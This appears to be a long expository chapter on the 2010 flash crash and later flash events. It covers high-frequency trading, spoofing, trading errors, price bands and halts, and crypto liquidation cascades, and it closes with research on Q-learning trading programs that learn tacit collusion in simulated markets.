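The table uses B = 5,920, the average number of contracts traded per minute over the previous three days, and shows the pace once volume has settled.

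| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Total volume | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1B | 590 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 5 | 1.8B | 970 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10B | 5,300 | 14 minutes |

Doubling k from 5 to 10 eventually makes the program sell five and a half times as fast. The increase is gradual because the program responds with a minute's delay. With k at 10, volume would be 1.9B after one minute, 2.7B after two and 7.7B after thirteen. If k were above about 11.1, volume would never settle.

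The values of k are invented, but the real sale was fast. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that one firm under investigation had only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. The same fund had sold 75,000 contracts in a day once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

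Kyle, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, concludes in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that hot-potato trading made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2013) offers some indirect support. It compares the price falls in five crashes with the falls expected from the amounts sold. In the two flash crashes among them, prices fell further than expected, which suggests that selling quickly pushes prices down more.

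But the loop can explain only part of the crash. In the 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues found that "fundamental sellers", accounts that sold much more than they bought that day, sold over 80,000 contracts net during the 13-minute fall, more than twice the program's 35,000. In a later draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014) report that volume per minute over the whole crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Some of this trading surely came from other investors reacting to the fall.

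Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, as concluding from the crash that volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" when markets are volatile. High volume would normally reassure a seller, but to absorb the fund's order, the market needed buyers willing to keep the contracts for more than a few seconds.

### What the high-frequency traders did

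Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary cause of the day's volatility.

Kirilenko and colleagues could check this because they had the account numbers for every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the intermediaries, which had traded actively on the first three days while keeping their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 accounts, as market makers. Then they measured how each group's holdings changed with the price from second to second, and whether this relationship differed while the price was falling on 6 May.

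The high-frequency traders did not trade significantly differently on the day of the crash, but the slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders' share of volume fell only from 34% to 29% that day, so there was no general withdrawal from the market. At first they bought from the sellers, which slowed the fall. But shortly before the trading halt they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, just as the price dropped sharply again. The market makers held their contracts until after the halt.

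High-frequency traders often took the last offers at a given price just before the price moved. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting buyer's offer, but 55% of the last hundred contracts sold before the bid fell. They traded similarly on 6 May. In a calm market, this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that in a falling market the same trading also deepens the fall, and they concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without causing it. The published version is more cautious. Prices and traders' holdings affect each other, and the estimates can't show which drove the other.

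The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, which is 8% of the fund's order. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. A mixed group that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the difference. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the high-frequency traders could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without drastically changing their strategies.

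### Why so few buyers stood ready

Two years before the crash, the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published a model in which markets crash without any bad news. In the model, being ready to trade at every moment costs money, so intermediaries maintain only the capacity that ordinary trading pays for. When a sudden surplus of sell orders exceeds that capacity, the price has to fall until it is low enough for someone to take on more risk.

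Suppose the staff and capital needed to absorb another 10,000 E-minis cost $20,000 a day, and the market needs this extra capacity on one day in 500. On that day, a firm with the capacity buys 10,000 contracts at 10 points below their normal price and makes 10,000 × 10 × $50 = $5 million. Spread over 500 days, that is $10,000 a day, half of what the capacity costs. The firm can't buy at a 60-point discount instead, because its own buying would stop the price from falling that far. So no firm adds the capacity, even if every firm expects a crash sooner or later.

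The thin market is therefore an equilibrium. It is harder to say whether it is also Pareto-inferior. More capacity would have helped traders who sold at the bottom, but at the expense of those who bought there. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, later work by Huang and Wang suggests that making traders coordinate their supply of liquidity could increase overall welfare.

The E-mini data fit this model, since intermediaries took on no more contracts on 6 May than on the days before. This confirms that their capacity was limited, but not that the cost of standing ready to trade was the reason.

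The model does not depend on computers either. Fischer Black argued in 1971, when exchanges were first considering full automation, that large orders would always move prices, whatever the technology. Blaming automation for the thin market would require showing that it made standing ready to trade more expensive.

### The race for speed

Fast traders may have done that by exploiting slower ones. The E-mini's price usually moves first, and SPY's price follows on the stock exchanges, whose computers are in New Jersey. For a few milliseconds after the E-mini rises, some intermediaries still offer SPY at the old price. A trader with a faster connection can buy from them before they update their offers, a practice known as sniping.

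Aldrich and colleagues measured how quickly offers for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange responded to changes in the E-mini. On 6 May 2010 the shortest delay was 7–8 milliseconds, and by 9 August 2011 it was 4–7 milliseconds. Between those dates, one company opened a faster fibre-optic cable and others built microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey. Light needs almost 4 milliseconds for the trip, so traders had little more speed to gain.

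Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that this race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms compete for sniping profits of 10 a year, and a fast connection costs 3. If both are equally fast, they split the profits; otherwise the faster firm takes them all. The table shows what one firm earns.

| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is slow | 5 | 0 |
| Firm is fast | 7 | 2 |

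Each firm does better with the fast connection whatever its rival does, so both buy it and earn 2 instead of 5. The slower intermediaries lose 10 in either case, and pass at least some of that loss on to investors through worse prices. If both firms stayed slow, they would gain and nobody else would lose, except perhaps the companies that sell the connections. In the two-seller market, by contrast, high prices hurt buyers but helped sellers. The race is therefore a clearer example of a Pareto-inferior equilibrium than most of the pricing cases.

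It is less certain that the race made the crash worse. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues reasoned that sniping makes it costlier and riskier for slower intermediaries to stay in the market, which would leave fewer of them to absorb a large sale. They could not estimate the cost because the CFTC had cut off academics' access to the data after their first results appeared. But the same technology also made intermediation much cheaper, and fast traders supply a great deal of liquidity on ordinary days. Nobody has measured the net effect on the day of the crash.

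### When the two markets came apart

Normally, when someone sells E-minis in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY, so buyers of SPY indirectly absorb part of the sale. Menkveld and Yueshen (2018) argue in *The Flash Crash* that this arbitrage broke down, so the fund had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market.

*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) gives as its main evidence that prices for the same asset diverged. It reports that the gaps became unusually large seconds before the steepest falls, both between the E-mini and SPY and across exchanges for the 31 hardest-hit shares in the index. For 3M, prices on one exchange began to diverge from those on the others just before the share plunged.

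Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY failed at about 2:44:27 and did not recover until about 2:53:33. By 2:44:27 the fund had been selling for 12 minutes and prices had been falling steeply for about two minutes, so the failure cannot have started the crash. It could help explain why the last minute before the halt was so violent. They call their evidence "suggestive".

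Aldrich and colleagues checked whether information had stopped flowing between the markets. Offers for SPY on Nasdaq responded to the E-mini as usual until the halt, even in the last minute before it, when arbitrage had supposedly failed. The response disappeared only after the halt and returned at about 2:55. Traders in New Jersey could therefore see what was happening in Chicago when prices in the two markets diverged.

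Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits. As the price fell, they could keep buying E-minis and selling SPY at an apparent profit, but their positions in each market kept growing, and they had no good chance to close them unless prices moved in both directions. If this is right, the link between the two markets broke because of limited capacity too. Their explanation also suggests that the halt only partly solved the problem, because the widest gaps between the E-mini and SPY came after 2:46:30, when prices were already recovering.

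### Signs of trouble before the crash

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed in 2011 that intermediaries had reason to leave well before 2:32. They measured how one-sided trading was. In simplified form, their method divides trading into blocks of equal volume and calculates, for each block,

|buys − sells| / (buys + sells),

where each trade counts as a buy or a sell depending on which side was in a hurry. A block with 600 sells and 400 buys scores 0.2, and one with 900 sells and 100 buys scores 0.8. An intermediary facing a long run of high scores may suspect that the sellers know something, and in any case ends up holding contracts that are losing value. It has good reason to stop buying and sell what it holds, which makes trading more one-sided still.

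Easley and colleagues measured abnormally high levels of one-sided trading in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed that this measure gave a useful warning, finding that it peaked after the crash and predicted volatility mainly because it rose with trading volume. The idea that one-sided trading drives intermediaries away remains plausible and fits the scarcity of buyers that afternoon, but the measure is weak evidence for it.

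Faulty data may also have frightened traders. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades reached the public with growing delays as the crash began, eventually arriving 90 seconds late. The recovery started soon after the data feed began to label these trades as late. Traders who saw stale prices mixed with current ones might sensibly have stopped trading. But the delays could instead have been a symptom of the crash, if a flood of trades slowed the reports. Aldrich and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

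### Navinder Sarao's false orders

Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it by spoofing. Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao's program typically offered 600 E-minis at each of four prices, from the fourth-best to the seventh-best in the order book, and was meant to cancel or move these offers before anyone could accept them. To other traders, 2,400 more contracts appeared to be for sale. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

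Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders could have moved the price. On 34 days in 2010 and 2011, they compared the surplus of sell orders in the book with the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at those four prices went with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). A fall of that size every five seconds for an hour would add up to about 10 basis points, whereas the E-mini fell by about 500 in the minutes before the halt. When they left out the day of the crash, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

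The order book contained far more sell orders than usual in the half-hour before the crash. The same was true on several days in late April and early May, and no crash followed.

An average over 34 days may understate the effect of false orders in a market already short of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues concede that other programs might have used Sarao's orders as a signal, and that this might have led some traders to leave the market. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and argue that nobody could have foreseen a crash as a result of his orders.

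Sarao's guilty plea rules out the claim that nobody in this market acted maliciously, but it does not establish that the crash required malice. A rough test for structural risk is to consider what would have happened if one agent had behaved better. The available estimates suggest that the crash would have been much the same without Sarao.

### Fault and losses

The test has a different result for the fund. Aldrich and colleagues agree with the regulators that the large sale, carried out this way on a day when traders were already nervous, is enough to explain the crash. If the program had stopped selling below a certain price, or had spread the sale over five hours as the fund had done before, prices would probably not have collapsed that afternoon.

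Accounts differ on how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a company that supplies market data, argued that the program never accepted buyers' existing offers, but only posted its own and waited for buyers to accept them. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund's trading records, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available at once. The fund was careless to ignore price in a $4.1 billion sale, but there is no sign that anyone there knew what would follow.

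When the regulators' report came out, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). This still seems fair despite Sarao's conviction. A more careful fund would have avoided this crash, but the market would still have been thin for the next large seller. The fast traders were entitled to limit their holdings and to sell some when the price fell.

The fund was also among the biggest losers. It sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had failed, when the E-mini was at times more than 1% cheaper than SPY. Yueshen estimates in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that selling then cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2–6% of the value of the sale. Buyers who held those contracts for half an hour made a corresponding profit.

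Many of the other losers were small investors whose stop-loss orders had triggered sales at absurdly low prices. The exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60% away from earlier prices, including sales of Accenture shares for a cent, but an investor whose shares had sold at 55% below their earlier price had to accept the loss.

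## Later flash events and the safeguards they tested

In 2010 one seller traded carelessly in a thin market. If the thin market was the deeper cause, similar events should have followed elsewhere, with other sellers or with no obvious seller, and several did. Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues (2022), in a working paper for the EU's markets regulator, say that flash events became more common over the preceding decade. Under the definition in *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019), the term covers sudden price rises that soon reverse as well as crashes.

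### Three reversals in three markets

| Market and date | Sudden move | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | Yield fell from 2.02% to 1.86% | About 6 minutes | Back to 1.99% within 5 minutes |
| SPY, the S&P 500 fund, 24 August 2015 | From 5.2% to 7.8% below the previous close | 5 minutes | Above its opening price within 5 minutes, but down 4.2% at the close |
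| Sterling against the dollar, 7 October 2016 | Fell about 9% | About 40 seconds | Most of it within 10 minutes |

A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the Treasury event was a price spike of roughly 1.4%. That would be a small move for a share, but it was startling in the world's deepest government bond market. According to a joint report by the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other authorities, yields had covered a wider range in one day only three times since 1998, each time after major policy news.

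The only notable news that morning was slightly weak retail sales data at 8:30. Going by past reactions, it should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. The spike came an hour later, at 9:33, with no news. As in 2010, heavy trading hid a shortage of liquidity, with volume at 6 to 10 times its usual level while the orders waiting in the book had shrunk to about a fifth of their average.

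The investigators could see which firms had traded, but they found no large order, like the fund's in 2010, that explained the spike. Firms' overall holdings changed only modestly while it lasted. Bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while offered hardly any bonds for sale. Automated trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. Both responses were sensible ways to limit risk, but together they left the order book nearly empty. The report found no single cause, though its findings were preliminary and its data left out trades between dealers and their customers.

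Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, also found no single cause. It attributed the fall partly to the hour, to options traders who had to sell sterling as a hedge, and to stop-loss orders. Some staff on duty also knew too little about which algorithms suited such conditions, which seems to have worsened the fall.

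Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, used the past relationship between one-sided orders and price changes to estimate how much of the fall the sell orders could explain. In the first 15 seconds sterling fell 1.8%, about what one would expect from a large sale. But they estimated that all the observed selling should have lowered the price by only 1.03% to 2.87%, depending on the model's settings. More than two-thirds of the total fall therefore came from something else, most likely the disappearance of buyers.

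In *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported that banks and other dealers had cut their trading in sterling–dollar derivatives from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders stepped in, but bought too little to stop the fall. This complicates the popular account that high-frequency traders leave the market in a crash and human traders step in to stabilise it.

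The Treasury spike had no identifiable trigger, so there is no one whose better behaviour would clearly have prevented it. That makes it a purer example of structural risk than the 2010 crash, although a very small one.

### When one firm makes a mistake

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Its routing software turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. That is about 1,500 trades a second. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one server. The old code on that server should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but Knight had moved that function and never retested it. The mistake cost $460 million and almost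 bankrupted the firm, Finance Magnates (2013) reported.

Knight's case was an accident in the ordinary sense. One more check by one more technician would probably have prevented it.

Citigroup's mistake of 2 May 2022 is harder to classify because the market's reaction was so large. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed that figure into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion at about $7,700 a unit. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

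Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of that. By the time the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, the bank had sold $1.4 billion. This was 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3% of the mistaken basket.

An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. Sweden's index fell about 8%, and Nasdaq Stockholm (2024) concluded that the trader and Citigroup's weak controls had "initiated and predominantly caused" the drop. BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put total turnover on the Nordic exchanges during those eight minutes at €378 million. Even if Citigroup had made all of those sales, that is a modest amount to take 8% off a national index. The error started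 the fall, but the shortage of buyers while London was on holiday also contributed to its size.

Both firms already had a duty to prevent such mistakes. Since 2011 the US market access rule has required brokers to check for erroneous and duplicate orders, and for orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits (Mondaq). Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under that rule, according to the SEC (2013). Britain requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, together fined Citigroup about £62 million (the PRA's share is in its *Final Notice* (2024)). Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the size of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such limit.

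A working limit would have stopped the Citigroup order, so the rule was sound but the bank complied with it poorly. But such checks catch orders that a firm did not mean to place. The fund in 2010 meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and the Treasury market event involved no outsized order. Preventing those events would take a safeguard that acts on the whole market.

### Price bands and halts

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, called "limit up-limit down". Each band is set around a reference price, the share's average over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside it. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) reports that the limits for large companies at the time were 5% above and below the reference price for most of the day, and 10% just after the opening and before the close. If the lowest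 offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

A 5% band would have prevented Accenture's shares from falling from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, because it would have blocked trades below about $38 until a pause had given buyers time to arrive. A separate rule halts all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close.

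Both safeguards faced a severe test on 24 August 2015. Shares were already falling before the market opened, and SPY still ended the day down 4.2%, which suggests that much of the decline was not a flash crash. The extra plunge after 9:30 was strange, and the prices of some exchange-traded funds were even stranger.

Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can do this only if they know what those shares are worth. By 9:35 that morning, the New York Stock Exchange, which opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to an SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The price bands also set off 1,278 trading halts over the day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

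The halts prevented bad trades in individual shares but made the funds that held those shares harder to price. Suppose shares that make up a fifth of a fund are not trading, and could resume anywhere between 5% and 25% down. If they all move together, the fund's value is uncertain by 4%, far more than an arbitrageur usually earns on a trade. Many arbitrageurs responded by demanding wider margins or withdrawing their bids, and some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings, according to the fund company Global X.

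This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, although Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that all hold the S&P 500 and so had the same missing share prices. Two of them followed the index future fairly closely, with the gap between buying and selling prices about six times as wide as usual. The third was halted twice, and between the halts its gap grew to more than 250 times its average. The halts may have frightened traders away, or the fund may have halted because traders had already left. Gerig and Murphy's data fit both accounts. In their data, the funds most likely to pause were those with the largest jumps in volume, the largest drops in waiting orders and the closest links to the S&P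 500.

The market-wide halt never triggered. The official index uses only prices from the exchange where each share is listed, so New York-listed companies that had not yet opened there were counted at Friday's price. The index showed a 5.2% fall when SPY was down 7.8%. A halt probably would not have helped, because one that began at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50, ten minutes after SPY had climbed back above its opening price.

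Exchanges and the SEC have since fixed several of these faults. An SEC paper notes that most halts had been in securities with no trade in the opening auction, and that a change to the plan in July 2016 followed that finding. A later amendment made reopenings more uniform, which Markets Media expected to reduce repeated pauses (one fund had paused 11 times). The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) dealt with the doubled bands around the opening and the close. In Gerig and Murphy's sample, 78% of the funds that paused first paused in the opening 15 minutes, when the doubled bands applied. Narrower bands would have blocked more of the absurd prices but might also have caused more halts.

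Halts can also remove a price that another market relies on. When sterling fell in 2016, an automatic pause stopped trading in sterling futures. Noss and colleagues say this may have reduced liquidity in the currency market itself, because some dealers use the futures price to set their own.

A price recovery after a trading halt does not show that the halt caused it. Prices recovered seconds after the five-second halt in 2010. The Treasury price also reversed within minutes, though trading there never stopped. The case for price bands is stronger, because they make trades at a cent or at $100,000 impossible whatever else happens.

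### Hurrying to sell before a halt

A halt may also cause the fall it is meant to stop. If traders expect one, they may rush to sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose a share trades at 96 and trading halts if the price falls to 95. A trader who has to sell today expects to get 97 if there is no halt, but only 92 after one. If the chance of a halt is h, waiting is worth 97 − 5h on average, so selling at once is better when h is above 20%. It can be an equilibrium for most traders to wait or for most to sell at once, because a halt is unlikely until many of them sell. Traders have no reason to rush, though, if they expect the halt to bring in buyers and the share to reopen at 97.

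China provided the best-known example in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the index had fallen 7% within minutes of reopening from the first halt, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Chinese shares kept falling that month after the suspension, so fear of a halt was not the only reason to sell.

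American evidence on the magnet effect, in which traders withdraw because they see a price band coming, is inconclusive. Tests described by the SEC found that liquidity deteriorated around price-band events about as much as it did in other large price moves. These results don't show whether the bands caused traders to withdraw or liquidity would have deteriorated anyway.

Trading halts are still a defensible safeguard. After the Citigroup error, Verena Ross, who chairs the EU's markets regulator, called their role central, but told Euronews (2022) that a discussion of their design might be warranted. Stockholm already had halts for individual shares on the day of the error, but its index still fell 8%.

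### Forced sales in crypto markets

On 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of cryptocurrency bets in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours. According to *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), the trigger was an unexpected announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports. News set off the fall, so it was not strictly a flash crash. It is still instructive because the rules that amplified it and the trades on one of the exchanges are public.

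Most of the bets were perpetual futures, contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price and never expire. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a fall of roughly 10% wipes out a trader's entire stake. The exchange's software closes the position before that point, at whatever price is available, so that the exchange isn't left with the debt. The sale lowers the price, which may trigger the forced sale of another trader's position.

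How dangerous this loop is depends on λ, the dollars of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling sets off. Initial forced sales of V grow to a total of

V/(1 − λ).

If each forced sale triggers an average of λ further forced sales of the same size, the loop doubles the initial forced sales at λ = 0.5, and the total grows without limit as λ approaches 1. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) measured λ on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade, and found it was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The loop therefore added between 11% and 25% to the initial forced sales, so the usual picture of a crash that feeds on itself seems wrong for this exchange. The damage depended more on the size of the original shock, how many positions were close to their limits, and how quickly buyers withdrew.

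The figure is low partly because Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63% of the forced sales without sending them to the order book. It also covers only one exchange, so λ for the whole market would be higher if sales on Hyperliquid lowered prices elsewhere and caused liquidations there.

The backstop itself harmed some traders. When traders' stakes do not cover their losses, the exchange can resort to auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes winning traders' positions. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes left a shortfall of $304.5 million, and that the exchange took $704.6 million from winning traders to cover it. The paper describes this as eight times the amount needed, but its figures give 2.3 times. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid partly or fully closed out many accounts within five minutes. Some of those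 traders may have held their winning positions to offset losses elsewhere, in which case they were left with only the losses.

This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, since the borrowers chose their risks and the software worked as the exchange had said it would. The exchange can still be criticized for letting so many people borrow so heavily, because its designers knew that a sharp fall would force mass sales.

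Garcia Seuma found no reliable early warning in seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Price movements showed a typical sign of growing instability before five of them, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Trading became more persistently one-sided before all six crashes with data, much as Easley and colleagues had claimed for the 2010 flash crash. In two of the six, though, the change was within the range of ordinary days, so an exchange that used it as an alarm would either miss some crashes or get frequent false alarms.

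## Learning traders in simulated financial markets

Nobody has shown that the programs in these crashes learned from experience. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where Q-learning programs are given an asset's true value and learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell. The programs learned to limit their trades, which raised their profits above the competitive level and made prices less accurate. In later work, the same economists found that programs able to plan ahead can also create bubbles that end in a sudden fall.

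### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Suppose two traders learn that a contract priced at $100 is really worth $112. Each contract they buy raises the price by one cent, and they pay the final price for all of them. If one trader buys x contracts and the other buys y, the first earns

x(12 − 0.01(x + y)).

| | Trader buys | Rival buys | Price | Trader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
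| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back as a cartel would | 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Only the rival holds back | 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

The traders face the same dilemma as two sellers who would both like to charge the joint-profit price. The price reflects two-thirds of the $12 of good news when the traders compete, but only half when they act as a cartel.

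In each period of the simulation, a new asset, such as an option about to expire, trades and then pays out its value. Two informed traders know that value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Contrarians, whom Dou and colleagues call information-insensitive investors, ignore the news, sell when the price is above its usual level and buy when it is below. A market maker sets the price and takes whatever orders are left over.

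Each informed trader's program chooses among 15 order sizes based on the current asset's value and the last asset's value and price. It has no access to the other trader's orders. Its table has 46,500 entries. Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, and each session runs until neither program has changed its strategy for a million periods.

With little noise and many contrarians, the average profit gain was about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect cartel. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, a gain of 0.75 means that each trader buys 350 contracts instead of 400, the price is $107, and each earns $1,750.

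### Punishing a rival through the price

In that quiet market, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. Each program avoids trading aggressively as long as the price moves about as far as it should when both show this restraint. If the price moves further, both trade aggressively for a while, which reduces their profits. These periods resemble the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can sustain such strategies only in a market with little noise and many contrarians. Noise matters because traders can infer what the other did only from the price. In the simulated market, an asset's value typically differs from its average by about 1. The most profitable way to cheat on a cartel would then move the price by about 0.12. A typical random order moves it by 0.0002 in the quiet market, where the cheating would be obvious, and by 0.2 in the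 noisy one, where it would be easy to miss.

Contrarians matter because, without them, the market maker sets the price mainly by guessing the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders then have to keep their orders small to avoid revealing what they know, and the price again reflects mostly noise.

At first both programs trade largely at random, and large orders earn high profits. Once both regularly place large orders, prices follow the news closely and profits fall. Their profit estimates for large orders keep declining until small orders have the higher estimate after moderate price moves. When both programs place small orders, price moves stay moderate and profits are good, which reinforces the habit. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, and this works as the punishment even though the programs do not reason about threats.

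To test the finished strategies, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected random order that hurt both trading programs. When it equalled 2.5%, 11.5% or 15% of a program's usual order, both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time. They did not react when it equalled 0.25%. This pattern looks like a trigger, though part of the explanation may be that the programs record only 31 price levels, so a tiny change may not register.

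The researchers also forced one program to place a larger order than usual. It earned more in that period at the other program's expense, but then both traded aggressively and earned less. The most convincing test removed the last price from the programs' memory, which cut the profit gain to zero. The high profits in the quiet market therefore depended on the programs using the last price.

The result was close to an equilibrium, in that neither trader could gain from a small change in strategy. A search over longer plans might still find a profitable change, as it did for the Q-learning sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested.

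### Giving up on large orders after bad luck

In the noisy market, a program did not react when its rival traded aggressively, yet each program earned about as much as in the quiet market. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers said they had expected the price-trigger result but that this one surprised them.

The explanation is a bias in how the programs learn. In the earlier example of a contract worth $112, if the rival buys 350, a trader earns $1,750 on average by also buying 350 and $1,800 by buying 400. But random orders typically move the price by $2.40 in either direction, which changes the profit on 400 contracts by $960. With a learning rate of 0.01, the programs give recent results so much weight that their estimate of the profit on 400 contracts is typically off by about $68, however long they practise, so they can easily miss the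 $50 advantage of the larger order.

If a lucky streak makes the program overestimate the profit from a large order, it keeps placing the order and soon corrects the estimate, but if an unlucky streak makes it underestimate the profit, it stops placing the order and rarely corrects the estimate. Large orders bring larger swings in profit, so the program abandons them more often and ends up trading cautiously. When both programs do this, both earn more than they would under competition, which Dou and colleagues call collusion through "artificial stupidity".

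| | Price-trigger strategies | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many contrarians | Much noise, or few contrarians |
| When one trader places a larger order | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other does not react |
| Effect of more noise on the profit gain | It falls | It rises |
| Effect of more patience on the profit gain | It rises | It hardly changes |

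As with sellers who misjudge demand, a trader with better software would gain immediately by trading more. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues found that the bias fades when the learning rate is close to zero. At a rate of 0.0001, the typical error in the example would drop from $68 to $7, but the program would need far more experience to learn anything.

Competition may not force traders to make their programs learn more accurately. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose their own learning rates, both could settle on less accurate rates, even though either would have gained by switching alone. A far-sighted firm might also choose not to upgrade its software because its rivals would upgrade in response.

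The two mechanisms also need different remedies. A regulator could stop price-trigger strategies by limiting what programs remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may be more prone to the learning bias. Such a limit could therefore help in a quiet market but do harm in a noisy one.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

In the quiet market, each informed trader earned about 54 per period, in the simulation's units, and the contrarians lost about 108. The model's formulas imply that the contrarians would have lost about 98 if the informed traders had competed. Collusion therefore accounts for about a tenth of their loss, and the rest comes from trading against better-informed traders.

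In the noisy market, the contrarians lost 88 and the noise traders 20. Noise traders lose money because their own orders move the price against them, and by the same formulas they would also lose about 20 under competition. The contrarians therefore again account for almost all of the extra losses, although Dou and colleagues say the learning traders' high profits in this market come from both groups.

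In the example, when each trader buys 350 contracts instead of 400, the price ends up $5 from the true value instead of $4, and reflects 58% of the news instead of 67%. The paper measures how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of random ones. On that measure, a profit gain of 0.75 implies that prices are about 23% less informative than at the competitive level.

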